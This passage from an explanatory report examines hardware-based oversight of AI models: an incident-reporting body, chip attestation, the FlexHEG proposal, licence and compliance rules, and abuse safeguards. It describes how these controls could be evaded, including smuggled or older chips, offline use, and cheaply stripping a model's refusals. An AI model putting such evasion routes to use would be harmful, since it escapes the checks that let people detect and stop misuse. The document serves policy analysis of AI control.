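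Willing operators could take part immediately, though they would need some protection from punishment for reporting their own failures. Negligent ones would rarely submit anything, because they are not looking for dangerous behaviour. A hostile operator might join to find out what others had detected, or falsely report a competitor's model. The body would therefore have to verify its members and restrict sensitive reports to those who needed them. It could still learn about a private copy from a victim or a bank, but only after the model's activity had reached systems or people outside the machine running it.

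### Chips that attest to what they run

Gomes proposes moving part of the oversight into hardware, because model files are easy to copy, while advanced chips are physical objects that come from a few companies. The proposal relies on attestation, which lets a chip prove to an outsider what software it is running.

The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a program starts, a protected part of the chip calculates the program's digital fingerprint and signs it with the key. An outside checker confirms that the signature came from a genuine chip, then compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs. If someone has changed the program, its fingerprint will not match.

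A proposed system called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees) would put a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. The second processor could enforce rules as well as report on compliance. It could certify that a training run had used less than a certain amount of computing power without revealing the model or its data.

Gomes suggests three initial rules. Chips would keep signed records of training runs above a certain size. Only registered copies of the most capable models would run, and only on approved hardware. Chips would report their compliance at regular intervals and lose some capability if they missed a deadline. A machine that had to stay offline could check a locally stored licence, which someone would renew periodically.

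None of these rules involves reading a user's requests, which protects privacy but means that someone could use a fully licensed machine to write fraudulent emails. The rule on training runs would probably miss attempts to remove a model's refusals, because these can take very little computing power. The rule on registered copies is hard to apply to an ordinary open-weight model, because the files will run on any suitable chip that does not enforce it. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could use them, but people would then lose some of the independence they value in open models. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated such methods at the scale of the most capable models.

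The hardware is also far from ready. Full FlexHEG systems would mostly require new chips, while existing chips would remain in use for years. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips and TSMC makes them, so the plan depends heavily on two companies. Some trusted execution environments, which are protected areas for running software, already exist, but most are on general-purpose processors (CPUs). In the tests Gomes cites, AI chips (GPUs) ran models about 12 times as fast as CPUs on average. Keyfort, a research system, can move a protected program to another machine with 0.7 seconds of downtime, but this has been tested only with up to 16 kilobytes of stored data. By comparison, GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to Cornelißen.

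Control over the chips could itself be dangerous. A government that can switch off a criminal's machine may also be able to switch off a newspaper's, and a manufacturer might use the same controls against competitors. Gomes cites a warning that even allied countries might avoid chips that a foreign government could disable remotely.

Several safeguards could limit that power. Imposing a restriction could require digital signatures from several parties, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to activate them. Independent groups could audit public, tamper-evident logs of each decision, and the powers would expire unless governments renewed them. These safeguards would make secret abuse harder, but they would not prevent a group of governments from agreeing to use the system against people they all disliked.

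A willing operator could use attestation to prove to customers that its detector was running. This may be the most practical early use, because it requires no control over anyone else's machine. Negligent operators would benefit if new chips came with the protections switched on. A hostile operator would look for older or smuggled chips. US authorities said in December 2025 that they had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months. Until most older hardware is out of use, someone like the fraudster running Heron Free at home could keep using the same computer.
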